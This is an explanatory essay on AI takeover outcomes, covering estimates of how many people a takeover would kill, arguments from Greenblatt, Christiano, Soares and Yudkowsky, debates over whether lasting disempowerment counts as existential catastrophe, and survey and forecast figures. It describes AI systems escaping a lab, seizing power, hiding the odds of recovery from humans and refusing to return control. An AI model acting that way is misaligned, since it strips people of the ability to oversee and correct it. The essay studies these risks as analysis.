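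The ways of sparing people that use the fewest resources are not the most pleasant. Keeping the Earth habitable uses more resources than keeping people in shelters on a ruined planet, and shelters use more than uploads (digital copies of people's minds). Greenblatt thinks uploads might use only a trillionth of the available resources. An AI with a very slight concern for humans might therefore save the people but destroy everything around them.

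In a comment on Soares's 2023 post, discussed below, Christiano calculates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and a billionth about $100,000. Societies spend far more than that on protecting nature, on strangers they hardly care about, and on honouring gods that many people don't believe in. He thinks an AI with preferences even roughly as varied as ours could easily spend as much on us.

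The AI might keep people alive because it cares a little about them for their own sake, or because others, such as aliens it meets later, offer it something in return. Greenblatt includes "acausal trade" in the second reason. In such a trade, two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. For example, a civilisation that had built AI safely might reward distant AI systems that had spared their makers, if it expected those systems to anticipate the reward. Greenblatt told a reader that maybe 60% of his optimism depended on trade of one kind or another.

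He gives three reasons why a small concern for humans might not be enough to save them. An AI might be impatient, so that a month's delay would lose it far more than a billionth of what it wanted. (An impatient AI would also have less reason to take over, and more reason to accept a deal from humans.) Several AI systems might be in an industrial race, in which any that paused to build shelters would fall behind. Or an AI might never get round to saving humanity, because this might be the kind of tiny task that large organisations are bad at, one that needs few resources but has nothing to do with their main work.

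Greenblatt thinks a small concern is about 85% likely and that there is a 20% chance it wouldn't suffice:

0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68

This gives roughly a 70% chance that people survive the expansion. He raises it to about 75% because some AI systems might care a great deal about people, and others might not want to expand quickly.

The result depends almost entirely on the 85%. One reader accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance that AI systems would have any such concern at no more than 10–15%. With 12% in place of 85%, the formula gives a 10% chance of survival.

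A small concern for people also does little to prevent deaths from the other two causes. An AI that would give up a billionth of its resources to save people probably wouldn't accept even a 1% greater chance of losing a war to do so.

### How the numbers add up to half

Greenblatt's guesses for the three causes, all of which assume that a takeover has happened, are:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
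|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | About 25% of people die on average |
| A wish to kill | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

The chances of extinction come to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt estimates that about 35% of people die from all the causes together. The average share of people who die is therefore:

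25% + 75% × 35% ≈ 51%

Greenblatt's figure is the average share of people who would die in a takeover, whereas Christiano's similar figure of 50% is the chance that *most* people would die. If a quarter of takeovers caused extinction and the rest each killed exactly 35% of people, the chance that most people die would be only 25%, but the average share would still be 51%.

In 2023, Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, but he later cut this to about 20%. After publishing the 2025 notes, he became somewhat more pessimistic about industrial expansion and put the chance that it would kill most people at maybe 35%.

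Greenblatt's figures also depend on what he means by death. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them, without their informed consent, into someone extremely different. If AI systems rewired every human brain to approve of those systems, he would call it extinction, even though eight billion human bodies would still be alive. Uploading everyone would leave no human bodies, but he wouldn't count it as death if they had all freely chosen it.

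He defines extinction as every human being dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. By this definition, AI systems that killed all but a thousand people would not have caused extinction if the survivors had descendants. Systems that let everyone live to old age but prevented any births apparently would have. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would probably find the first case far worse, but someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival might prefer it.

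### Few deaths or nearly everyone

Levin argues in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026) that a conflict with AI is unlikely to kill about half of humanity, and would probably end either with few deaths or with extinction. An average death toll of half of humanity may therefore not describe a typical takeover.

One reason is that people would fight back. If the oceans began to boil, humans would resist as hard as they could, and they would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Another is that defences tend to fail suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians until it loses. Levin also compares takeover to plane crashes. Most airline accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Very few kill around 35% or 50% of the passengers.

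The 35% in Greenblatt's calculation is an average, so it could come mostly from cases in which nearly everyone dies rather than from intermediate death tolls. But Levin's argument is a good reason not to plan for a disaster that kills half of humanity.

Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence causes extinction or leaves only a tiny remnant of humanity, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. Levin then says that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. The post doesn't show the calculation, but the figure fits if only the first two outcomes count as takeovers and about half of humanity dies in the second:

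(29% + 4%) / (29% + 8%) ≈ 89%

If so, the 89% leaves out every takeover in which hardly anyone dies. If 10 of the 63 percentage points were peaceful takeovers, like the one with the eight billion comfortable people, the average would fall to 33/47, or about 70%, without any change in how many people Levin expected AI to kill.

### The case that everyone would die

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect extinction. On the Clearer Thinking podcast that year, Soares explained that if AI systems don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

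Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, starts with an AI that is completely indifferent to people. However much energy it had elsewhere, such an AI would use the Earth's plants and animals as fuel if they contained more energy than it takes to collect them. Even if it left the Earth alone, it might surround the Sun with solar collectors, which would freeze the Earth.

People might also build a rival superintelligence, and Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill everyone than to watch them all forever.

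People sometimes reply that humans haven't wiped out cows or horses. Soares points out that the number of horses fell sharply once people had cars, and that many of the remaining horses are alive because people like them. People keep cows because they can't yet turn the same matter into something more useful. A sufficiently advanced AI could turn the matter in a human body into a better worker or trading partner than the human was.

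Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that a superintelligence wouldn't spare people just because doing so would take few resources. He compares the Earth's share of the Sun's light to $77 of the roughly $170 billion owned by Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire. Arnault could easily afford to give any particular stranger $77, but he doesn't, because he doesn't want to.

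Yudkowsky says the comparison with Arnault shows only that needing few resources is not enough to save people, because the AI must also have some reason to keep them alive. Arnault would spend $77 on something he wanted, and an AI that wanted people to live could keep them alive even if the solar system were small. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

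Greenblatt and Christiano agree with that, so they disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about whether the AI would have a reason. Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about people, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the book's website, makes the related claims that AI is unlikely to care about us even slightly and that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

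Christiano replies that evolution made most people care a little about weaker creatures without anyone having to solve alignment. AI systems learn from human writing and are rewarded for treating people well, so he sees no reason to be confident that they would end up a million times less kind than we are. This is a fair reply to near-certainty, but humans are only one example. We don't know how rare such kindness is, or whether an AI would keep any once it could do as it liked.

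### What "caring a little" means

Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something *like* humans, but he doubts that this would help us. People who care about nature might, if they had the power, remove predators to spare their prey or redesign a forest to look nicer. An AI that cared about humans in the same way might replace us with creatures that better suited its tastes.

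An AI's concern for humans may also not earn them a proportional share of its resources. A reader of the Redwood Research notes described a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. This shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples, because a peach is always the better choice.

Suppose an AI can reach a billion galaxies and would have to give up one of them to spare humanity. If it sets aside a billionth of its resources for humans, as a rich person might give a fixed share of income to charity, we survive. If it instead puts that galaxy to whatever use it most prefers, sparing us has to compete with everything else it could do with a hundred billion stars, and we probably lose. Both systems care a little about people, and they might give an interviewer the same friendly answers.

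Greenblatt agrees that only the first kind of concern would save us, but thinks it is fairly natural. He says that even people who try to do the most good they can probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The reader thought this was a quirk of human minds that training would be unlikely to produce in a very capable AI. Neither had direct evidence, because nobody has yet observed an AI in a position to make that choice.

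The two sides also imagine different kinds of takeover. Christiano thinks complete indifference is less likely to cause mass death than war between AI systems, weak systems that can't win safely without killing people, or systems with a specific aim that people get in the way of, such as turning the Earth into a data centre. He considers war the most likely cause. A few days' head start gains almost nothing for AI systems as a whole, but it could decide which of two rivals ends up with nearly everything, and neither could stop to build shelters for people without risking defeat.

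Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If one does, Christiano's first two dangers mostly disappear, and human survival depends on that AI's goals. If many AI systems of similar strength take over, people could die even if all of those systems preferred to spare them.

Part of the disagreement is only about what "dying" means. Suppose AI systems destroy everyone's bodies but store records of their brains, and aliens buy the records a billion years later and bring the people back to life in a zoo. Soares accepts that something like this could happen but would still say that everyone had died. Greenblatt would agree, unless the people were content with it on reflection. Greenblatt doesn't think such cases affect his estimates much, because keeping people physically alive would take only slightly more resources.

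*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* still found something "unresolved" about the argument in September 2024, after several rounds of debate. A figure close to either 0% or 100% still seems hard to justify. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that there would have to be a reason for people to survive, but there are several possible reasons, and the two would have to show that all of them fail.

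### Why the answer may matter little

Several people who have argued about how many would die after a takeover don't think the answer matters much. Greenblatt writes in the Redwood Research notes that coming to believe a takeover would kill 25% of people rather than 90% probably shouldn't change what anyone does. Christiano finds the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%. Soares has said he doesn't think about the question much.

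If the chance of takeover is 20%, the chance of extinction is 5% on Greenblatt's figures, or 19% if 95% of takeovers lead to extinction. Both are far higher than most people would accept from any other technology, and both are reasons to do the same things, such as working on alignment and slowing down dangerous projects. Greenblatt, Yudkowsky and Soares also care a great deal about what humanity could achieve in the long run, and think a takeover would probably ruin that even if everyone survived. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the lost future and the deaths as separate losses in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, where they say that a rush to superintelligence would destroy their hopes for the future and also kill countless people alive today.

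Most people probably don't divide their concern in this way. As a commenter on Soares's post pointed out, they care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If the writers who warn of certain death are more worried about the galaxies, they have a particular duty to get the claim about death right. The commenter compared these writers to climate activists who told people that missing the next emissions target would soon kill everyone. Soares answered that he had only meant to explain what an indifferent AI would do, and that he suspected most people would care about more than their own families' comfort if they thought about it.

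The commenter seems right. Someone with an incurable illness might accept a considerable risk of takeover to speed up medical research if most people would survive a takeover, but not if nobody would. The same applies to a government weighing a long halt in AI development against the lives AI could save in the meantime.

The number of deaths could also affect which precautions are worth taking. Better vaccines and disease surveillance might not prevent an eventual AI takeover, but they could save many lives if a weaker system tried to take over using a pathogen and failed. Greenblatt mentions in the Redwood Research notes that such measures could reduce deaths without stopping a takeover. Someone who expected several failed attempts first would value them far more than someone who was sure that every takeover ends in extinction.

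## Whether lasting loss of human power is an existential catastrophe

Suppose AI systems take over without killing anyone, and people never regain their power. Carlsmith's sixth premise is that this would be an existential catastrophe, provided nobody intended it. He gives the premise a probability of 95%, the highest in his argument, and says he hasn't thought about it very much.

He limits the premise to unintended disempowerment because he doesn't think humans have a deep right to rule over the AI systems they build. Sharing power with AI systems, especially conscious and cooperative ones, may eventually be the right thing to do. But he wants people to choose it deliberately and understand why, rather than have AI systems force it on them.

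Carlsmith is concerned partly that some AI systems may be moral patients, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. People could harm such systems by training or confining them carelessly, and the systems might have just claims to political rights. Nobody yet knows how to tell which systems are moral patients. Carlsmith fears that people will build them anyway, and that some of these systems will try to seize power before anyone has worked out how much they should have.

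Even someone who is optimistic about AI rule has a reason to want humans in control for now, because humans can share power later but may be unable to regain it if AI rule goes badly. The drawback is delay, which matters to anyone old or ill who might have benefited from what the AI systems could do.

### What "potential" means

Bostrom and Ord both define existential catastrophe in terms of lost potential, so whether AI rule qualifies depends on what potential is. Ord describes losing it as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", but deliberately doesn't specify how the possible futures determine our potential.

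The simplest approach is to measure potential by the best future still open. On a scale from 0 (immediate extinction) to 100 (the best future people could reach), the best open future before a takeover is worth 100. Afterwards, the AI systems in charge are still able to bring about that future, though they almost certainly won't. The best open future is therefore still worth 100, and by this measure no potential has been lost. Carlsmith says a good future is open to such systems only in the sense that jumping out of a window is open to him.

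Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects this approach with the example of a global dictatorship that people have about a 1% chance of ever overthrowing. The best future is still possible, but the dictatorship is surely the kind of event the term should cover. She adds that perhaps no future ever becomes strictly impossible, since a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore an extinct humanity atom by atom.

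Expected value, the average value of possible futures weighted by their probabilities, avoids this problem. Suppose that before the takeover there is a 50% chance of a future worth 100 and a 50% chance of one worth 20, so the expected value is 60. After the takeover, there is a 0.1% chance that the AI systems choose the future worth 100 and a 99.9% chance that they choose one worth 5. The expected value is now about 5, so the takeover has destroyed more than 90% of it.

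But expected value can also fall when nothing has got worse. Suppose people think the universe is equally likely to have room for a civilisation worth 100 or, because it is much smaller than it looks, one worth only 2. The expected value is 51. If astronomers then discover that the universe is small, the expected value drops to 2, a loss of 96%. Carlsmith points out that this discovery would count as an existential catastrophe, even though the universe was the same size all along.

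Ord also considers measuring potential by the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best possible policy. Greaves objects that many catastrophes are catastrophes because we don't expect people to act well. Under the best possible policy, for example, a dictator would step down, so by this measure the dictatorship would destroy no potential. The objection applies to an AI takeover if the AI systems count as part of humanity, because the best policy would then include their giving up power or ruling wisely. If they don't count, the takeover does destroy potential, because even the best human behaviour can achieve little once humans are powerless.

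If acting as well as possible would have raised the expected value from 60 to 90 before the takeover, the approaches give these results:

| Meaning of "potential" | Before the takeover | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the best future still open | 100 | 100 |
| Expected value | 60 | About 5 |
| Expected value if humans and AI systems all act as well as possible | 90 | 90 |
| Expected value if humans alone act as well as possible | 90 | About 5 |

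### Attempts to repair the definition

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. It also uses the example of a totalitarian regime from which humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. Bostrom's definition requires a permanent loss, so if people did escape, it would seem that no existential catastrophe had occurred. Under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, the catastrophe occurs when the regime takes over, and a later escape is an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that causes a large gain in expected value.

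If the hope of escape disappears instead, they count this as a second existential catastrophe, which is slightly odd because the second loss can be much smaller than the first. Suppose life under the regime is worth nothing, and people have only a 1% chance of escaping to a future worth 100. The regime's arrival reduced the expected value of the future from 100 to 1, and losing the chance of escape reduces it from 1 to 0. But each event destroys all or nearly all of the expected value that remained at the time.

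Cotton-Barratt and Ord mean objective probabilities, which solves the problem of the astronomers' discovery, because the news doesn't change how likely the universe was to be small. But it is hard to say what these probabilities are. If the laws of physics fix everything in advance, the actual future always had a probability of 1. Greaves suggests using the chances that appear in ordinary descriptions of the world, such as President Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban Missile Crisis had between a one-in-three and an even chance of ending in nuclear war. These descriptions range from biology to political science, however, and it isn't obvious which to use.

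She leans towards using probabilities based on the evidence people have, but asks what an event would cause rather than what people should expect once they learn it has happened. Her example is a dictatorship that uses AI to make itself permanent. Only its inner circle knows it is permanent, so everyone else reasonably hopes to overthrow it.

Suppose people think there is a 90% chance of overthrowing the regime, which would lead to a future worth 60, and a 10% chance that it is permanent, which would make the future worth 5. The expected value is 54.5. If they learn that the regime is permanent, the expected value drops to 5. But the discovery didn't make the regime permanent, so on Greaves's approach it caused no loss. The catastrophe was the arrival of a permanent regime, whether or not anyone knew that it was permanent. The same reasoning applies to the astronomers, whose discovery didn't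 make the universe smaller.

An existential catastrophe could also be defined by how much value an event actually destroys, regardless of probabilities. Greaves considers this reasonable, but it has the strange consequence that helping someone across the road could be an existential catastrophe. Doing so slightly changes who meets whom and which children are born, and one of those children might become a permanent dictator.

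She prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the *permanent* loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value, measured against immediate and painless extinction. She suggests that a large fraction might be 90%, but 50% would also be reasonable.

Whether eight billion people living comfortably under AI rule have suffered an existential catastrophe can depend on what fraction of expected value must be lost. If their future is worth 24 and a future under human control would have been worth 60 on average, the loss is 60%, which is a catastrophe by the 50% standard but not by the 90% one. If the future under human control would have been worth only 40 on average, the loss is 40%, which is not a catastrophe by either standard. Someone who expects people to squander their future should therefore be less inclined to call AI rule an existential catastrophe.

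### Whether a good future needs humans in charge

Aschenbrenner thought 95% was much too high when he reviewed Carlsmith's report. He expected people to fight hard against an AI with terrible goals, and probably to win. He therefore thought that most systems that did take over would have only slightly wrong goals, and that people wouldn't much mind them. His example was an AI that maximises honestly measured GDP, which does a great deal for human welfare but neglects opera. He compared the typical result to a party one dislikes winning an election.

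The argument depends on people being better at stopping systems with terrible goals than systems with slightly wrong ones. Suppose there are 100 attempted takeovers, half by each kind. If people stop 90% of the terrible systems but only 20% of the others, 5 terrible systems and 40 slightly flawed ones succeed, so 89% of successful takeovers are fairly mild. If people can stop only 20% of each kind, half of the successful takeovers are terrible.

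In his replies to Aschenbrenner, Carlsmith says that correction won't be so easy, and that in most of these cases people would badly want to stop the takeover but be unable to. He also doubts that slightly wrong goals lead to slightly worse futures. GDP and welfare rise together in today's economy, but they might stop doing so if a very powerful system pursued GDP alone, for instance by building millions of houses a day that nobody lives in. He worries that the systems' goals would have nothing to do with what people care about, rather than that the systems would be evil, as the Nazis were.

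Aschenbrenner also suggests that AI systems might have better values than ours. Evolution is a crude process, yet it produced creatures with a sophisticated morality, so training might too. A more intelligent system might also be more likely to know what is right. For these reasons he would halve the probability that disempowerment is a catastrophe. If the sixth premise had a probability of 50%, Carlsmith's overall estimate would fall from 5.1% to 2.7%.

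Carlsmith doesn't expect intelligence to lead to good values. If someone programs an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't make it see that it should win, or that it should reduce poverty instead. He finds it harder to judge whether intelligent agents would learn to cooperate for strategic reasons, but thinks it would be unwise to rely on this when AI systems are much more powerful than people.

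He seems right about this, but it isn't enough to justify 95%. The chess program's goal came from a person who wanted something odd, while developers try to give their systems goals that people will like, and may partly succeed. Carlsmith acknowledges that partial success, or happiness among the AI systems themselves, could make the outcome better, and that someone sufficiently pessimistic about humanity would see less at stake. Aschenbrenner, for example, thinks an AI that maximised GDP might do better than present-day society, which he fears could stay on one planet and decline.

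The writer Zvi Mowshowitz takes a position between these two in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*. He says a future under AI succession need not be doomed, but making it good would be extremely hard, and the chances look especially poor if people lose control by accident.

### Self-government as part of a good future

In the arguments so far, human control is useful because it leads to good results. Others think that people governing themselves is part of what makes a future good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) comes close to this view by counting permanent loss of human agency as an existential outcome even if people survive and prosper, though people can have agency without supervising every machine. The paper adds that the loss must be extensive enough to limit humanity's future potential, and that judging this involves deciding which kinds of influence matter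 and whose interests count. It doesn't settle how much self-government is worth.

The strongest evidence for the view is a thought experiment in which AI rulers give people exactly the health, wealth and happiness they would have achieved by themselves. Many people would still feel that they had lost something important, much as an adult might resent a guardian who made every decision correctly. Greaves allows that a large enough loss of this kind could in principle count as an existential catastrophe, even though most of the cases that worry researchers involve a loss of welfare. By the 50% standard, someone who thought self-government made up 60% of a good future's value would call its loss a catastrophe, but someone who put it at 10% would not.

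One objection is that hardly anyone has much power now. A voter in India shares the choice of government with nearly a billion others, and would barely notice losing that one vote's influence. This shows that the value of human power can't lie mainly in each person's own share. It could still lie in people's collective control over decisions, which humanity would lose even though no individual ever had it.

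Matthew Barnett puts much less weight on lasting loss of human power. Commenting on Dung's argument, he says he more or less expects humans to receive less than 1% of the world's income, and would find this acceptable as long as they live well and are safe from mistreatment. He thinks permanent poverty and oppression would be much worse, but less likely.

### AI successors whose lives could matter as much

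Barnett argues, more radically, that a civilisation of AI systems could be worth as much as a human one. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he takes the viewpoint of a total utilitarian, who wants as much welfare as possible, no matter whose it is. On this view, it isn't obviously bad if AI systems have different preferences from humans, as long as they get what they want and are conscious, or at least have preferences that count morally.

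He gives several reasons to expect them to be conscious. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in both lines, it is probably not a rare accident. Most theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and a machine could process information that way too.

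Barnett doesn't think an AI's life would be worthless just because its goals seem pointless to us. To him, a person's wish for a luxury watch seems no nobler than an AI's wish for a paperclip, and satisfying either could make somebody happy. He also thinks AIs that learn from human writing will pick up many human ideas about what is valuable.

Christiano has argued the opposite. In a passage that Barnett quotes, he says people who would be happy to leave the universe to AI tend to compare AI to the children we raise. He thinks comparing AI to the companies we create would be just as accurate, and imagines an "automated PepsiCo" spreading through space in pursuit of something like profit. Barnett replies that even this company's AI systems could be conscious and enjoy their work.

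That doesn't fully answer Christiano, because a civilisation that enjoys making paperclips might produce only a tiny fraction of the welfare that the same resources could support. Barnett responds that he expects humans to spend most of their wealth on comfort for themselves and their families, and to preserve wilderness that could have held data centres full of happy digital minds. Few people are total utilitarians, so a future under human control might not contain much more welfare than one under AI control.

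This argument is stronger if "potential" means expected value than if it means the best future available. Both civilisations might fall far short of the best possible use of the universe, but the AI civilisation might have lost little or nothing compared with what humans would probably have done. Barnett concludes that aligning AI could be good or bad from a total utilitarian viewpoint, and he sees no strong reason to favour either answer.

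He doesn't conclude that a takeover would be fine, because he thinks AI that shares human preferences would be much better for the people alive at the time. He also counts their deaths as a major reason to fear extinction. But he rejects the view that the human species has a special value beyond that of its members. Someone who held that view might delay a cure for ageing by 100 years, and let billions of people die, to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Even that view wouldn't make disempowerment a catastrophe, since the species could survive indefinitely under AI rule.

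### Which AI systems would count as successors

Bostrom's term "Earth-originating intelligent life" and Ord's term "humanity", which includes any new moral agents that people create, could both include AI successors. According to Convergence Analysis, Ord focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, so if they fail, the capacity to push the world towards what is best or just would disappear.

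The two wordings could give different results for an AI that had replaced humanity and cared only about clicks on a website. The AI would be intelligent and come from Earth, so under Bostrom's wording intelligent life wouldn't have gone extinct, and the question would be whether its future is desirable. Under Ord's wording, the AI might not count as a successor, because it could understand every moral argument people had made and never act on one.

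Greaves looks for intelligence and for sentience, which is the capacity to have experiences such as pleasure and pain. But she says a takeover by non-sentient AI systems need not be an existential catastrophe if they went on to create huge numbers of other beings with good lives. How AI systems use their power may therefore matter more than their own traits.

According to *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, Christiano tries to work out how to identify an acceptable successor through a thought experiment about which simulated civilisations would deserve to inherit the world. He still concludes that it is better to build aligned AI. He also warns that whether an AI's interests matter is a different question from whether it would be a good successor, though the two are subtly related. A child's interests matter a great deal, for example, but that doesn't make a child fit to run a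 country.

If the answer depends on which AI systems take over, Carlsmith's word "unintended" matters as evidence of what those systems are like. Suppose that in one world people study a group of AI systems for fifty years and then vote to put them in charge. In another, identical systems break out of a laboratory, seize power, and rule in exactly the same way. If only the quality of the future matters, either both takeovers are existential catastrophes or neither is. But in practice, people who chose carefully would reject many bad systems, while nobody would have checked the ones that broke out.

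Someone who values self-government might also prefer the first world simply because people made the decision. Most forms of gradual disempowerment would involve no such decision. People might agree to each small transfer of power without ever deciding, with full knowledge, to give up all of it.

### Whether the loss is permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as an existential catastrophe only if people have permanently lost any realistic means of regaining power. Two societies in which AI systems make every important decision might look the same from outside, even if people could regain power in only one of them.

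The paper also distinguishes what has happened from what people think is likely. If a society has a 1% chance of regaining power, permanent loss is very probable but not yet established. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call the takeover a catastrophe immediately, because most of the expected value has gone. They would still call it one if people were lucky and regained power a century later.

Greaves at first leaves permanence out of her definition and then adds it because of an imagined case. A sadist creates an astronomical number of people, tortures them throughout their lives, and dies without leaving any lasting effects. This could be as bad as extinction, but it is unlike the dangers people actually worry about. Requiring permanence excludes the sadist, but it seems to bring back the problem of the regime with a 1% chance of escape. If people do escape, the loss wasn't permanent. One could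 avoid this by counting losses that people should expect to be permanent, though the definition would then sometimes include losses that turn out to be temporary.

People living under AI rule would find it hard to tell whether their loss of power was permanent. Suppose they start by thinking there is a 50% chance that it is permanent and that, if it isn't, they have a 20% chance of regaining power in each decade. After 50 years without success, they should be about 75% sure that the loss is permanent. After 100 years, when few people who remembered the takeover would still be alive, they should be about 90% sure, but they would never become certain.

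The calculation also assumes that people know the odds of success in each decade, which AI rulers could easily hide. In Greaves's example of the secretly permanent dictatorship, humanity might reasonably hope for recovery for as long as it exists. People might also make the opposite mistake and give up because the AI systems seemed invincible, when a serious attempt would have worked.

Measuring the loss is also a problem for later generations. Someone born under AI rule already knows about the takeover, so thinking about it doesn't change what they expect from the future, and they would find no loss from their own position. Greaves suggests judging such an event by the probabilities that held just before it happened. People born after the takeover would then ask what humans could have hoped for while they were still in charge.

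The failure-mode paper points out that people's failure to regain power by a certain date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Better evidence would show why they can't regain it. For example, they might have no factories or weapons that work without the AI systems' permission, or no way to organise without being overheard.

The hardest case is one in which only the AI systems can give power back. Recovery is realistic if they would do so when asked, but if they could and never would, it is no more realistic than Carlsmith's jump from the window. People could test the systems by asking for control of one power station. They would learn a good deal from a refusal but less from agreement, because the systems might grant small requests and still refuse to give up control of the army.

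## Thresholds for catastrophe in surveys, forecasts and laws

People who score forecasts or write laws usually define catastrophe by deaths or financial damage, because nobody could settle a bet or a court case about whether humanity had permanently lost most of its potential. Neither measure depends on who is in control, so AI systems could take over the world peacefully without reaching most of the thresholds now in use.

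### What AI researchers answered in 2023

One much-quoted survey question includes disempowerment but doesn't put a number on it. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year. That was about 15% of the people they contacted in autumn 2023. Three randomly chosen groups gave the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but each group answered a different version of the question:

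| Version | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The question about control got the highest answers, although it was narrower than the general one. Inability to control AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Terrorists might use AI to design a virus, for instance, while the AI did exactly as they asked. Answers to the control question should therefore be no higher than answers to the general one, but the median was twice as high. The mean was also higher, by 3.2 percentage points, which would imply a negative probability of extinction from all other AI dangers combined.

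Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave contradictory answers. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since a much smaller survey in 2022 had produced the same two medians. The control question probably led people to imagine a particular way the disaster could happen, which made it seem more likely. Whatever the reason, the 10% median isn't evidence that researchers worry more about loss of control than about AI in general. Wording alone could produce a gap of five percentage points between two surveys.

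A question that nearly all the respondents answered produced a similar result. They had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. Extremely bad outcomes, with human extinction as the example, got a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. Because that category is broader than extinction or severe disempowerment, and respondents had to assume powerful AI, one would expect the mean to be higher than those in the table, but it was lower. Respondents may have given a lower figure because they also had to leave room for good outcomes.

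Grace and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of some rare events. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticises the framing of the extinction question. The criticism is fair for the exact figures, but between 41% and 51% of the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues, depending on the version of the question, gave a probability of at least 10%, so a large share of them did not think the danger negligible.

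Respondents also had to decide for themselves what "similarly" meant. The eight billion people who live comfortably under AI rule have permanently lost their power, but only respondents who thought that was as severe as extinction would include their case in the answer. Because a single figure covers both outcomes, nobody can tell whether an answer of 5% was mostly about people dying or mostly about people losing power.

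These answers are now three years old, and AI has advanced considerably since. The *FAQ* of AI Impacts, the group that runs the survey, mentions a further round in 2024 with results "coming soon". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) is more recent but much less representative. It reports a median in the 40–60% range among people at a Harvard event, who answered an adapted version beforehand. That is about ten times the researchers' median, but the attendees had chosen to come to an event about AI risk, and they picked from ranges instead of writing in a number.

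*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) collected the newest answers to the original question, from 241 language models by 33 developers. Their median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas the human researchers' answers had run from 0% to 100%. The models' close agreement is weak evidence about the risk itself, because they learned from much of the same writing, which may well include the survey.

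### Forecasts that count deaths

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022 and reported in 2023, brought together experts on various dangers and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, it defined a catastrophe as an event that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction as a human population below 5,000.

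For events caused by AI, the median forecasts were:

| | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2050 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 5% | 12% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions, and nobody has yet been able to check superforecasters' accuracy over such long periods. Even so, the table shows that the estimates depend heavily on which outcome is being forecast. Two AI experts who agreed on every estimate could still give different impressions of the risk if one quoted the 12% and the other the 3%.

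Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people. According to Astral Codex Ten, probably nothing in recorded history would qualify, because Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's population but took decades. The five-year limit could also exclude deaths from gradual disempowerment. If AI companies outbid people for land and energy, and 1.5% of humanity starved each year, about 7% would die in any five-year period. This would never meet the tournament's definition of a catastrophe, even though half of the original population would starve within about 46 years.

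The tournament's definition can count humanity as extinct even if some people survive. If 4,000 people survived in shelters and had children, humanity would be extinct under that definition but not under Greenblatt's, which requires every human to die.

A takeover in which people survive doesn't count toward either question. A forecaster who was certain that AI systems would take permanent control of the world in 2040 without ever hurting anyone should still answer 0% to both.

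A follow-up project in 2023 brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the two groups' forecasts of an existential catastrophe by 2100 were roughly 20 percentage points apart, and discussion hardly changed this. They were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics' median forecast was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

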